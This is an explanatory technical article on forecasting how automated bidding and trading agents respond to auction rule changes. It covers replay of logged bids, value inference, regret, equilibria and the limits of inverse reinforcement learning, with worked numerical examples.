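# Predicting how AI bidding and trading agents will respond to a rule change when their valuations are hidden

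## The forecasting problem: known bids, hidden values, new rules

An auction collects bids for an item and applies fixed rules to decide who gets it and what the winner pays. Search engines and other online platforms sell advertising space this way, typically with a separate auction each time a user types a query or opens a page. Companies like Google and Microsoft run billions of auctions a day and often change the rules, according to *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019). Much of the bidding is automatic. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent kind of bidding agent that uses a language model to choose a bid for a keyword or campaign from a list of options, each with an estimated chance of winning.

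The platform records every bid, but it does not see what winning is worth to the bidder. This hardly matters while the rules stay the same, because past bids are a fair guide to future ones. It becomes important when the platform wants to change its rules, because it then needs a counterfactual forecast, a prediction of how agents will bid under rules that have not yet been in force.

### Values, profits and auction formats

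A bidder's *value*, written v, is what winning is worth to that bidder in money. If a shop earns 10 dollars on average from each visitor who clicks on its advertisement, its value for a click is 10. Let x(b) be the chance that a bid of b wins, and p(b) the average payment per round, counting rounds without a win as zero. The expected profit from bidding b is then

u(b) = v · x(b) − p(b).

Hartline (2026) uses this form in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of what economists can say about markets where learning software makes the decisions. The platform has all the bids and knows its own rules, so it can compute x and p for any bid the agent might have made, but it doesn't know v.

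In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so profit becomes (v − b) · x(b). Bidders who bid their full value earn nothing even when they win. They therefore bid less than their value, which is called *bid shading*, and win less often but profit from each win. How much they shade depends on the competition. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) uses a standard textbook case in which two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each does best by bidding half their value. Khaleti and colleagues note that first-price rules have spread in display advertising, the sale of banner and similar ad space on web pages.

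In a *second-price auction* the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Shading the bid can lose an item worth buying and never lowers the price of a win, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value.

Search advertising uses the *generalized second-price auction*. In its simplest version, the platform ranks advertisers by bid for several slots, and each winner pays per click the lowest bid that would have kept their slot. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that bidding one's true value is not always optimal in this auction, as it is in a second-price auction for a single item. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks a day and the next one 80, two rivals bid their values of 8 and 2, and a click is worth 10 to a third advertiser. If the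 third advertiser bids 10, it wins the top slot at 8 a click, for a daily profit of 200. If it bids 7, it wins the lower slot at 2 a click, for a daily profit of 640.

Any of these formats can include a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the platform will sell. In a second-price auction with a reserve, the winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger.

### What goes wrong when a platform replays old bids

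Suppose a single agent with a value of 10 bids against a hidden reserve price. The platform picks a new reserve each round, with every amount from 0 to 10 equally likely, and the agent pays its own bid if the bid reaches the reserve. A bid of b wins with probability b/10, so expected profit is (b/10)(10 − b), which is highest at b = 5. At that bid, the agent wins half the time and pays 5 per win, so the platform earns 2.5 a round on average.

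Now the platform considers charging the winner the reserve price instead of the bid. An analyst applies the new rule to the logged bid of 5. The bid still wins in the half of rounds where the reserve is below 5, and the reserve in those rounds averages 2.5. The analyst therefore forecasts revenue of 1.25 a round, half of what the platform earns today.

The agent, however, no longer has a reason to shade its bid, since the bid does not affect the price it pays and any reserve below 10 is worth paying. Its expected profit from a bid of b is now b − b²/20, which rises until b = 10. An agent that adapts will bid 10, win every round and pay the reserve, which averages 5. Revenue then doubles, whereas the replay predicted that it would fall by half.

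Platforms rely on replay. *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes the system Microsoft built to test changes to its Bing search advertising. The system runs past auctions through the modified software and predicts which advertisements users would have clicked, keeping the logged advertiser data fixed. At the time, it handled more than 10,000 optimization jobs a year. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) states that its estimate of the effect of different reserve prices assumes no reaction from users or advertisers.

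Live experiments do not easily show how advertisers will change their bids under new rules. Advertisers compete in overlapping sets of auctions, so a platform cannot cleanly apply the new rules to some advertisers and the old rules to the rest. Alaei and colleagues explain that a platform instead usually changes a random 1% of auctions or fewer. If clicks then cost 10% more in 1% of an advertiser's auctions, the advertiser cannot distinguish the increase from ordinary noise and does not respond. Bayir and colleagues report that Genie's predictions correlate with the results of live tests. This is good evidence about users' clicks but much weaker evidence about bids, because such a small test also leaves bids mostly unchanged.

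### Infer the value, then recompute the bid

In general, the analyst first uses the old rules to work out which value would make the observed bids sensible, then works out the best behaviour for that value under the new rules. In the example, an agent with value v maximizes (b/10)(v − b) by bidding v/2, so a bid of 5 implies a value of 10. Under the new rule, an agent with that value bids 10, which gives the correct forecast of 5.

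Economists call this structural estimation. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) applies it to Canada's auction of 3800 MHz radio spectrum, inferring bidders' values from their round-by-round bids and then simulating the sale under other policies. In machine learning, the first step is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour that earns a high reward. It infers the reward from observed behaviour, although many different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour.

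The inference depends on the assumption that the agent was bidding well. An agent with a value of 5 that naively bids its full value would produce the same log, with every bid at 5. It would still bid 5 under the new rule, so the replay forecast of 1.25 would be right for that agent.

So the analyst has to know or assume the agent's payoff. The profit formula v · x(b) − p(b) is one such assumption. If the software instead tries to win as many clicks as possible within a daily budget, using this formula to infer the advertiser's value from the bids gives the wrong number.

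The second unknown is how the agent learns. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) point out in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* that predicting the next bid requires knowing the agent's rule for updating its bids as well as its value. Suppose that after the switch to charging the reserve, the agent raises its bid each round by the slope of its profit curve, which is 1 − b/10 at a bid of b, multiplied by a fixed step size. With a step size of 1, the bids rise from 5 to 5.5 to 5.95 and on towards 10, and the platform's revenue exceeds its old level of 2.5 after six adjustments. With a step size of 0.1, this takes 54 adjustments. Both agents have the same value and end up at the same bid, but a platform that judged the change after twenty rounds would keep it if it faced the faster agent and drop it if it faced the slower one.

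Some agents may not adapt to a rule change at all. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of language models as bidders, found that many of the models' written plans were largely insensitive to the payment rule. As a result, shading bids below value, which made sense in a first-price auction, carried over to formats where it was a mistake. The frontier models in the study did better, either deriving a bid from the rules or bidding their value.

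The remaining unknown is how rivals will respond to the rule change. Suppose the agent with value 10 faces one rival in a first-price auction. The rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the rival bids half of it. The agent's best bid is 5, which always wins, so the platform earns 5. The platform then switches to a second-price auction, and the agent raises its bid to 10. Average revenue stays at 5 if the rival starts bidding its full value, but falls to 2.5 if the rival keeps bidding half. Even with a perfect model of the winning agent, the platform could not predict which of these would happen.

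### Regret and swap regret

Assuming that every observed bid was optimal is a lot to ask of software that learns by trial and error in a market that keeps moving. Noti and Syrgkanis see the same difficulty in classical inverse reinforcement learning for several agents, which typically assumes that the players hold consistent beliefs about one another. A weaker assumption is that the agent does nearly as well over time as it could have done with any single fixed bid. *Regret* measures the shortfall. If the agent bids b_t in round t and u_t(b) is the profit that a bid of b would have earned in that round, then after T rounds

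Regret = (1/T) · [ max_b Σ_t u_t(b) − Σ_t u_t(b_t) ].

Here are four rounds for an agent with value 10 that pays its own bid against a hidden reserve.

| Round | Reserve | Bid | Profit | Profit from always bidding 3 | Profit after swapping 4 for 2 and 8 for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | 10 | 14 | 16 |

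The best fixed bid in hindsight is 3, with a total profit of 14. The agent earned 10, so its regret is (14 − 10)/4 = 1 per round.

The last column of the table shows *swap regret*, a stricter measure. It compares the agent's total with what it would have earned by replacing each bid it used with the best alternative for the rounds in which it used that bid. Replacing every 4 with a 2 and every 8 with a 6 raises the total from 10 to 16, so swap regret is (16 − 10)/4 = 1.5. Swap regret is never smaller than regret, because the permitted swaps include replacing every bid with the same one.

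A *low-regret agent* is one whose regret is small or shrinks towards zero, whatever algorithm it runs. Low-regret algorithms are easy to build. Exponential weights, one of those Hartline reviews, picks each action at random, with a probability that grows with the total the action would have earned so far. With k possible actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round after T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For eleven possible bids and profits of up to 10, the bound is about 0.31 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. It holds only if the agent sees what every bid would have earned. Hartline also gives versions for agents that see only the result of their own bid, but these learn more slowly.

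An agent can have low regret and still respond badly to change. Hartline describes a game where an opponent plays one way for the first half and another way for the second. A learner that chooses actions by their total past payoff keeps avoiding the action that is now best, because it did badly earlier, and the opponent profits. An agent with low swap regret can't be exploited this way, at least in finite games where the players know each other's payoffs. When a platform changes its rules, an agent with a long memory of the old rules may take a long time to respond to the new ones.

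### What learning agents settle into

A forecast for a whole market must also predict how the agents will end up behaving as they react to one another. The classical answer is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which the players choose independently and none could gain by changing strategy alone. For example, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to bid their value in a second-price auction. Computer scientists have shown that finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case, even with two players, so there is no general reason to expect learning software to reach one quickly. Hartline adds that bids in frequent advertising auctions often cycle.

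Two looser concepts allow the players' actions to be correlated. In both, a hypothetical mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it. The distribution the mediator draws from is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player, after hearing their recommendation, would prefer a different action. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the mediator.

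Hartline illustrates the gap with a version of rock-paper-scissors that punishes ties heavily. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to choose which player gets scissors and which gets paper. Each player wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0. Committing to rock also gives 0, while committing to paper gives −3.5 and committing to scissors gives −2.5 because of the ties. No fixed move does better than following the mediator, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play paper knows that the other has scissors and would do better by switching to rock.

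The record of play over all rounds forms a coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if no player has regret, and a correlated equilibrium if and only if no player has swap regret. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions, but so do many other patterns of play, including endless cycles. An analyst who assumes low regret rather than Nash equilibrium is therefore less likely to be wrong about the agents, but must consider more possible outcomes.

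### One value or a range of values

The same looseness appears when the platform infers values from bids. Suppose it has the reserves and bids from the four-round table but does not know that the agent's value is 10. It can still compute the regret for any candidate value. A value of 9 gives a regret of 1.25, 10 gives 1, 11 gives 0.75, 12 gives 1 and 13 gives 1.25. If the platform assumes a regret of at most 1, the value lies between 10 and 12. Researchers call the set of all value and regret pairs that fit the log the rationalizable set. Picking the value with the least regret gives 11, which looks more precise than the range but is wrong because the true value is 10.

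Knowing only the range an agent's value falls in is enough to forecast some rule changes but not others. If the platform switches to charging the hidden reserve, an agent with a value of 10, 11 or 12 wins every round, and revenue is 5 in each case. If the platform switches to a fixed price of 11 instead, an agent with a value of 10 never buys and one with a value of 12 always does, so the revenue forecast is anything from 0 to 11 a round.

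Sometimes stronger assumptions shrink the range to a point. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, discusses the open auction with rising bids. In the textbook version, the price climbs steadily and each bidder drops out when it reaches their value, so an analyst can recover the distribution of values exactly. In a real saleroom, people call out bids when they like and in jumps. A bidder's last bid then shows only that their value is at least that high, so the analyst can only put bounds on the distribution.

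In other cases, bids reveal little about values because of the old rules. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulate a second-price auction with values between 0 and 1 and a reserve of 0.5. A bidder with a value below 0.5 earns nothing from any bid under the reserve, so those bids carry no information about the value. Forecasts for a lower reserve are very wide because they depend on these bidders, while forecasts for a higher reserve are tighter. Very high bids cause a similar problem. Bottou and colleagues note that some advertisers bid so much that a slightly different bid would change neither their clicks nor their costs, so their bids do not determine their values. Capping such bids would give the platform only a lower bound on those values.

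An analyst can also bound the forecast directly, without first estimating the bidders' values. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) does this when the analyst does not know what the bidders knew when they bid. A single linear program combines the equilibrium conditions of the old and new auctions and returns the lowest and highest revenue consistent with the data.

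## What inverse reinforcement learning can carry over to new rules

In the examples so far, the analyst knew the agent's profit formula except for one number, the value of winning. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the whole reward as unknown, and it covers agents whose current decisions affect what they can do later.

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, which might record its remaining budget and the result of the last auction, and takes an action a, such as a bid. It then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A *policy* specifies how the agent acts in each state.

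The *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving between states. In an auction, they depend on the platform's rules and the rivals' bids. If the next state records whether the agent won and what it paid, a rule change alters the dynamics but not the reward function R. An analyst could then learn R under the old rules and compute the best policy for R under the new ones. This works only if the agent's behaviour under the old rules is enough to identify the right R.

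### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A log of an agent's behaviour usually does not identify its reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes constant rewards, which are useless because they make every policy optimal and so fit any log.

*Potential shaping* produces less obvious alternatives. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

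R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The agent gets an extra 9 when it enters that state and loses 10 on the following step. Discounted by one step, the loss is also worth 9, so the two cancel. Over any path, the extra terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because s₀ is its starting state. R and R′ therefore lead to the same behaviour.

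Reward can also move between the possible results of a single action. If a bid is equally likely to win or lose, adding 5 to the reward for winning and subtracting 5 from the reward for losing leaves the bid's expected reward unchanged. *Next-state redistribution* is any change to the rewards that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same.

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the analyst thinks reward and behaviour are linked. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works this out for the three usual assumptions. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's expected long-run reward relative to the best action and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. A *maximum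 causal entropy* agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Under either assumption, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The third assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. Its behaviour then reveals less about its reward, because its choices show which actions are best but not by how much.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when it matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate and g(R) the answer the analyst wants. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Data from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent are sufficient for finding the best policy under the present rules, as are data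 from an optimal agent that uses all of its equally good actions. They are not sufficient for a counterfactual forecast, where g(R) is the best policy under the new rules.

### One log, two opposite forecasts

An example agent has two states, "won the last auction" and "did not win", and can bid high or low. A low bid never wins and brings a reward of 0. A high bid wins half the time. The table shows two reward functions the agent might have.

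| | High bid wins | High bid loses | Expected reward when a high bid wins 50% of the time | Expected reward when it always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | −2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

Agent A is an ordinary advertiser with a profit of 2 per win. Agent B might work for a firm that wants to raise a competitor's costs. In a second-price auction, a high losing bid sets the price the competitor pays, while winning leaves the firm with advertising it did not want. Under the old rules, a high bid is worth 1 to both agents and a low bid is worth 0, whatever the current state, so they behave identically even if they make Boltzmann-type mistakes. If the platform then changes the rules so that a high bid always wins, A keeps bidding high and B switches to low.

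B's reward is A's after a redistribution that moves 4 from winning to losing. Skalse and Abate illustrate the same problem with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight ahead or on either diagonal. Two different rewards both favour going right on this grid, but when the floor is no longer slippery, one still favours going right and the other favours going left.

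Skalse and Abate's general result covers any model of behaviour in which redistribution does not change the behaviour, including all three standard ones. If the new dynamics differ from the old at all, the rewards that fit the old behaviour do not all have the same best policies under the new dynamics. They also measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Whatever the true reward, the rewards that fit the data span the full distance of 1 under the new dynamics, even if the dynamics changed in only one state.

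When a rule change alters an action's chances of leading to each next state, old behaviour does not constrain the action's expected reward under the new rules. The analyst can redistribute the reward across the next states so that its expected value under the old chances stays fixed while its expected value under the new chances becomes any number. If the action's chances stayed the same, redistribution cannot alter its expected reward.

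Surprisingly, the theorem holds for a change of any size. Skalse and Abate had presumed in an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that a reward learned under similar dynamics would give similar behaviour. A third agent shows why there is no such guarantee. It gets −100 when a high bid wins and 102 when it loses, so a high bid is again worth 1 on average when half of them win. If the share of wins rises to 51%, a high bid is worth −1.02 and the agent stops bidding high.

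But few advertisers can have such a reward. If the analyst assumes that every reward lies between −10 and 10, a rise of one percentage point in the win rate changes the value of a high bid by at most 0.2, so a bid worth 1 is still worth at least 0.8. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the rewards and prove that, under a certain condition, a reward learned in one environment carries over to small changes in the dynamics. A platform may therefore be able to forecast the response to a small rule change from a single log. A new auction format is usually a large change, and bounding the rewards then does little to narrow the forecast.

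Potential shaping causes no trouble of this kind if the reward is written in terms of transitions, R(s, a, s′), because the extra terms cancel along any path under any rules. But they cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose an action brings an extra 90 now and an extra −100 one step later. At γ = 0.9 the net effect is zero, but at γ = 0.95 it is −5, and with larger numbers it could outweigh the rest of the reward. An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor for the agent can therefore get the wrong forecast.

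### Past rule changes as data

A second log, recorded under different rules, can distinguish agents A and B. With Boltzmann choices and β = 1, both agents bid high 73% of the time when half of high bids win. Suppose the platform once ran a version of its auction in which 80% of high bids won. A high bid was then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to A and 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8 to B, so A bid high 83% of the time and B only 31%. Each log gives one equation in the two unknown rewards, for winning and losing with a high bid. The analyst can solve the two equations for these rewards and forecast behaviour at any other win rate.

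Rolland and colleagues gave a general condition for this in 2022, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate. They write the reward as r(s, a), averaging over next states. Under dynamics P, the changes to r that leave behaviour the same have the form

Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This form depends on P, so a change that leaves no trace under one set of rules may be visible under another. If the same agent has acted under dynamics P⁰ and P¹, only changes that have this form under both remain undetected. Those are just the constants if and only if

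rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, and the matrix E copies Φ(s) to every action available in s. Each set of rules contributes |S| free numbers, and the −1 accounts for constants added to the reward, which can never be detected. Knowing the reward up to a constant is enough to forecast behaviour under any new dynamics, because adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes no decision.

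The condition assumes that the analyst knows the agent's policy exactly. Real logs contain sampling error, which has a larger effect on the inferred rewards when the two sets of rules are very similar. Suppose the second log came from an auction in which a high bid won 51% of the time instead of 80%. A high bid was then worth 1.02 to agent A. If sampling error makes the analyst estimate 0.98, the two equations give a reward of 0 for winning and 2 for losing. The analyst would then forecast that high bids are worth nothing to A under a rule where they always win, when they are worth 2. With the 80% log, an error of the same size would give a forecast of 1.93.

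Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-state example in which the rank condition holds, yet the exact negative of the true reward fits both logs almost perfectly and leads to very poor behaviour in a third environment. The true reward depends only on which state the agent is in, and the agent's actions barely affect the next state under either set of dynamics. The agent therefore has almost no reason to prefer one action to another, so other rewards that depend only on the state explain its behaviour almost as well. They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with *principal angles*, which measure how much the undetectable changes to the reward under one set of dynamics differ from those under another. If the agent has acted under two sets of dynamics that differ enough by this measure, a reward that fits both well enough carries over to any other.

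Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which dynamics an analyst should observe when observations are hard to obtain. Their method first cycles through all available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly selects the environment where the agent's behaviour would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observed runs, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

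Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method saw 100 runs of the agent, drawn either from a set of ten environments or from one of them. They then measured each method's largest loss of reward over 1,000 environments it had not seen. They ran one version of the test with ten environments that differed from each other to a similar degree, and another with uneven differences.

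| How the method learned | Loss, evenly different environments (×100) | Loss, unevenly different environments (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, choosing informative environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, cycling first and then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, cycling through the environments throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

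The last two rows matter most to a platform whose records cover only one set of rules. Copying the old behaviour, which is essentially what a replay of logged bids does, worked better than inferring a reward from one environment and optimizing for it. Reward inference did much better than copying when the agent had acted in several environments that differed evenly. When the differences were uneven, it did only slightly better than copying unless the method also chose which environments to observe.

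In another test, with 100 mazes, choosing informative mazes achieved as much in 20 runs as cycling through the mazes did in 100. The method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent then moved at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. An auction the agent cannot win is informative in the same way. In such an auction, agent A would be indifferent between a high and a low bid, while B would bid high 98% of the time.

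These results mean that a platform can learn from its past rule changes. A month with a different reserve price or payment rule is a second environment, and the platform already has the bids. It can also vary its rules on purpose to learn more. The theorems require the agent's reward to be the same in both periods, so a change that coincided with the holiday season is a poor source of evidence. They also require the agent to have adapted to each set of rules, which may take real bidding software weeks. Villin and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows which features of a situation the reward depends on and how random the agent's choices are.

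The past changes must also have revealed the preferences that matter under the planned one. Villin and colleagues show that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the observed environments reveal, more data from those environments cannot remove the remaining error. For example, a platform that has only varied its reserve price may know a lot about what an advertiser would pay to appear on the page, but not what the advertiser would pay to appear at the top.

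### What a known profit formula adds

The profit formula from the first section, v · x(b) − p(b), removes most of this ambiguity because it fixes the reward for losing at 0 and the reward for winning at v minus the price, so the analyst can no longer shift reward from one to the other. The formula rules out agent B from the start. One log is then enough to identify agent A, because if a high bid is worth 1 and wins half the time, a win must be worth 2.

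More generally, if two candidate values are v and v′, the expected profit from a bid of b differs between them by (v − v′) · x(b). The higher value favors bids that win more often, so the two values usually lead to different bids. Payments also fix the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would change no decision, but the formula rules this out because a price of 3 dollars must count as a loss of exactly 3 dollars. The remaining ambiguity is the one described earlier for bids below a reserve price, where x(b) is zero for every bid the agent would consider.

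Skalse and Abate (2023) note that their negative results may no longer hold if the analyst can restrict the possible rewards, but the restriction has to be severe. They find that common restrictions, such as assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, make little difference. Reducing the reward to a single unknown number is a much stronger assumption.

The risk of this assumption is that a wrong formula can fit the log perfectly. Applied to B's log, the formula gives a profit of 2 per win and reproduces every choice B made. It then predicts that B will keep bidding high under a rule where high bids always win, and the log contains no sign that this is a mistake. A past rule change would reveal it. In the auction where 80% of high bids won, the formula predicts high bids 83% of the time, but B made them 31% of the time. So even a platform that trusts the formula should check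 it against past rule changes.

The analyst also needs the right model of how well the agent optimizes. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which mistakes in that model are harmless when the rules stay the same. No mistake is harmless if the analyst assumes perfect optimality, but the Boltzmann model still leads to the correct optimal policy for any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Software that still mostly repeats bids it learned in an earlier market does not meet this condition. One way to include such learners is to assume only that the agent has low regret.

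### When the agent's beliefs are hidden too

Knowing an agent's reward function is not enough to predict its first response to a new rule. The agent's choice also depends on what it expects each action to lead to, and a log from the old rules may be consistent with different expectations about the new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem in a setting where the observer sees both the agent's decisions and the resulting utility, so the reward does not have to be inferred.

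They assume that the agent behaves as if it had an internal model of cause and effect and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. They call the agent *grounded* if its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where it was observed. The observer then tries to predict what a grounded agent would do after an intervention that fixes a variable Z at a value z. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

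Their running example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome, and Z = 1 in 40% of patients. The AI will now treat patients who all take a second drug that sets Z to 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The table gives the outcomes under treatments 0 and 1, in that order. The last two columns show the outcomes with the second drug under two models that both match the observed data.

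| Patient type | Z without the drug | Observed outcomes | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them and the models agree. For the other three types, no one has observed what happens when Z is 1. An AI with the first model chooses treatment 1, and one with the second chooses treatment 0.

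Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues states exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. Let c be the information the agent has when it decides. Among the cases in which the agent takes decision d, let w_d be the share with both c and Z = z, let m_d be the average of Y in those cases, and let q_d be the share in which Z did not have the value z. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

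m_d · w_d / (w_d + q_d) > (m_d* · w_d* + q_d*) / (w_d* + q_d*).

In the cases that q_d counts, Z had some other value, so the data do not show what the intervention would do. The inequality uses the worst possible outcome for d in those cases and the best possible outcome for d*. If d still does better, no grounded agent would choose d*.

Write P_d for the observed probability of an event when the agent takes decision d. If the agent has no additional information and Y is either 0 or 1, the condition reduces to

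P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1 > 0.

In the medical example, treatment 1 coincides with Z = 1 and a good outcome in 40% of cases, and treatment 0 coincides with Z = 1 and a bad outcome in 20%. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 is positive, but it is −0.4. The corresponding sum for treatment 1 is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The AI is therefore not even weakly predictable, because it might consider treatment 0 better by as much as 0.4 or treatment 1 better by as much as 0.8.

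The short form of the condition also shows when prediction is impossible. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 only if Z already had the value z in more than half of the cases, averaged over the two decisions. Suppose a platform plans to show one advertisement per page, and 90% of the pages in its log had only one. If 80% of high bids led to a profitable round on such a page, and 40% of low bids led to an unprofitable round on such a page, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. This is more than 1, so the observer can rule out low bids. If only 40% of pages had a single advertisement, the observer could not rule out either bid, whatever the profits were.

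Observing the agent in several environments tightens these bounds, as it does for rewards. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows part of its environment will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. This is a reason for a platform to publish a new rule in full before it takes effect.

The bounds widen further when the agent's utility is hidden. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own goal, which is met at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good. The limits of −0.4 and −0.8 then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes no connection between the agent's goal and the measured outcome, both limits fall to −1, their value without any data.

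These are worst-case bounds, and an observer who knows more about the causes at work can often narrow them. They also describe an agent that acts on what it learned before the change. Bidding software sees the results of each new auction and can correct its expectations, so the bounds apply mainly to its first response. But an agent that stops trying a bid because it expects the bid to do badly may never correct that expectation.

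### Identifying traders from their orders

*Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (Yang, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) was an early application of inverse reinforcement learning to automated agents in financial markets. It aimed to help regulators and market operators understand algorithmic trading in futures. It modelled trading as a Markov decision process and described each trader by the reward most likely to explain their orders. These rewards distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy, according to a summary by the trade publication Opalesque.

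*Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2015) developed the approach with a more flexible statistical model of the reward. Yang's thesis, *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, also described traders by the rewards most likely to have produced their actions.

This work uses inferred rewards to tell traders apart, and they do not have to be the traders' true rewards. Qiao and Beling (2013) see "little hope in learning the precise strategies" of high-frequency traders, but argue in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* that inferred rewards can still sort agents into groups, even if the agents are not rational. One of their tests used 400 simulated agents moving around a grid, half with noisy versions of one reward and half with noisy versions of another. Another used agents that followed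 rules of thumb instead of optimizing. In both, the results suggested that inferred rewards were a good basis for grouping agents by behaviour.

Classifying agents is easier than predicting how they will respond to a rule change, because the correct label depends only on how they behave under the present rules. Two traders who act alike receive the same inferred reward and the same label, which is the right result for a regulator who wants to know who is trading at high frequency today. Agents A and B from the auction example would also share a label, but a change to the market's rules could drive one of them out and leave the other trading as before. A classifier would not predict this difference, even if it labeled every agent correctly under the old rules.

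## Inferring values from equilibrium, and how far the forecast can be trusted

Once the analyst knows the profit formula, the only unknown left for each bidder is the value of winning. To recover it from a bid, the analyst needs to know how much a higher bid would have improved the chance of winning, which in most auctions depends on the rivals. Economists usually assume that the market is in equilibrium, so that every bidder knows how rivals tend to bid and responds with the most profitable bid. The analyst can then estimate each bidder's chances of winning from the logged bids and work back from a bid to the value that makes it optimal, a method called *equilibrium inversion*.

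### From a bid to a value

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, developed the standard version for first-price auctions. Suppose N bidders have independent values from the same distribution, which the analyst does not know. Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b, which is the rate at which G rises there. A bid of b beats one rival with probability G(b) and all N − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ᴺ⁻¹, so the expected profit is

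(v − b) · G(b)ᴺ⁻¹.

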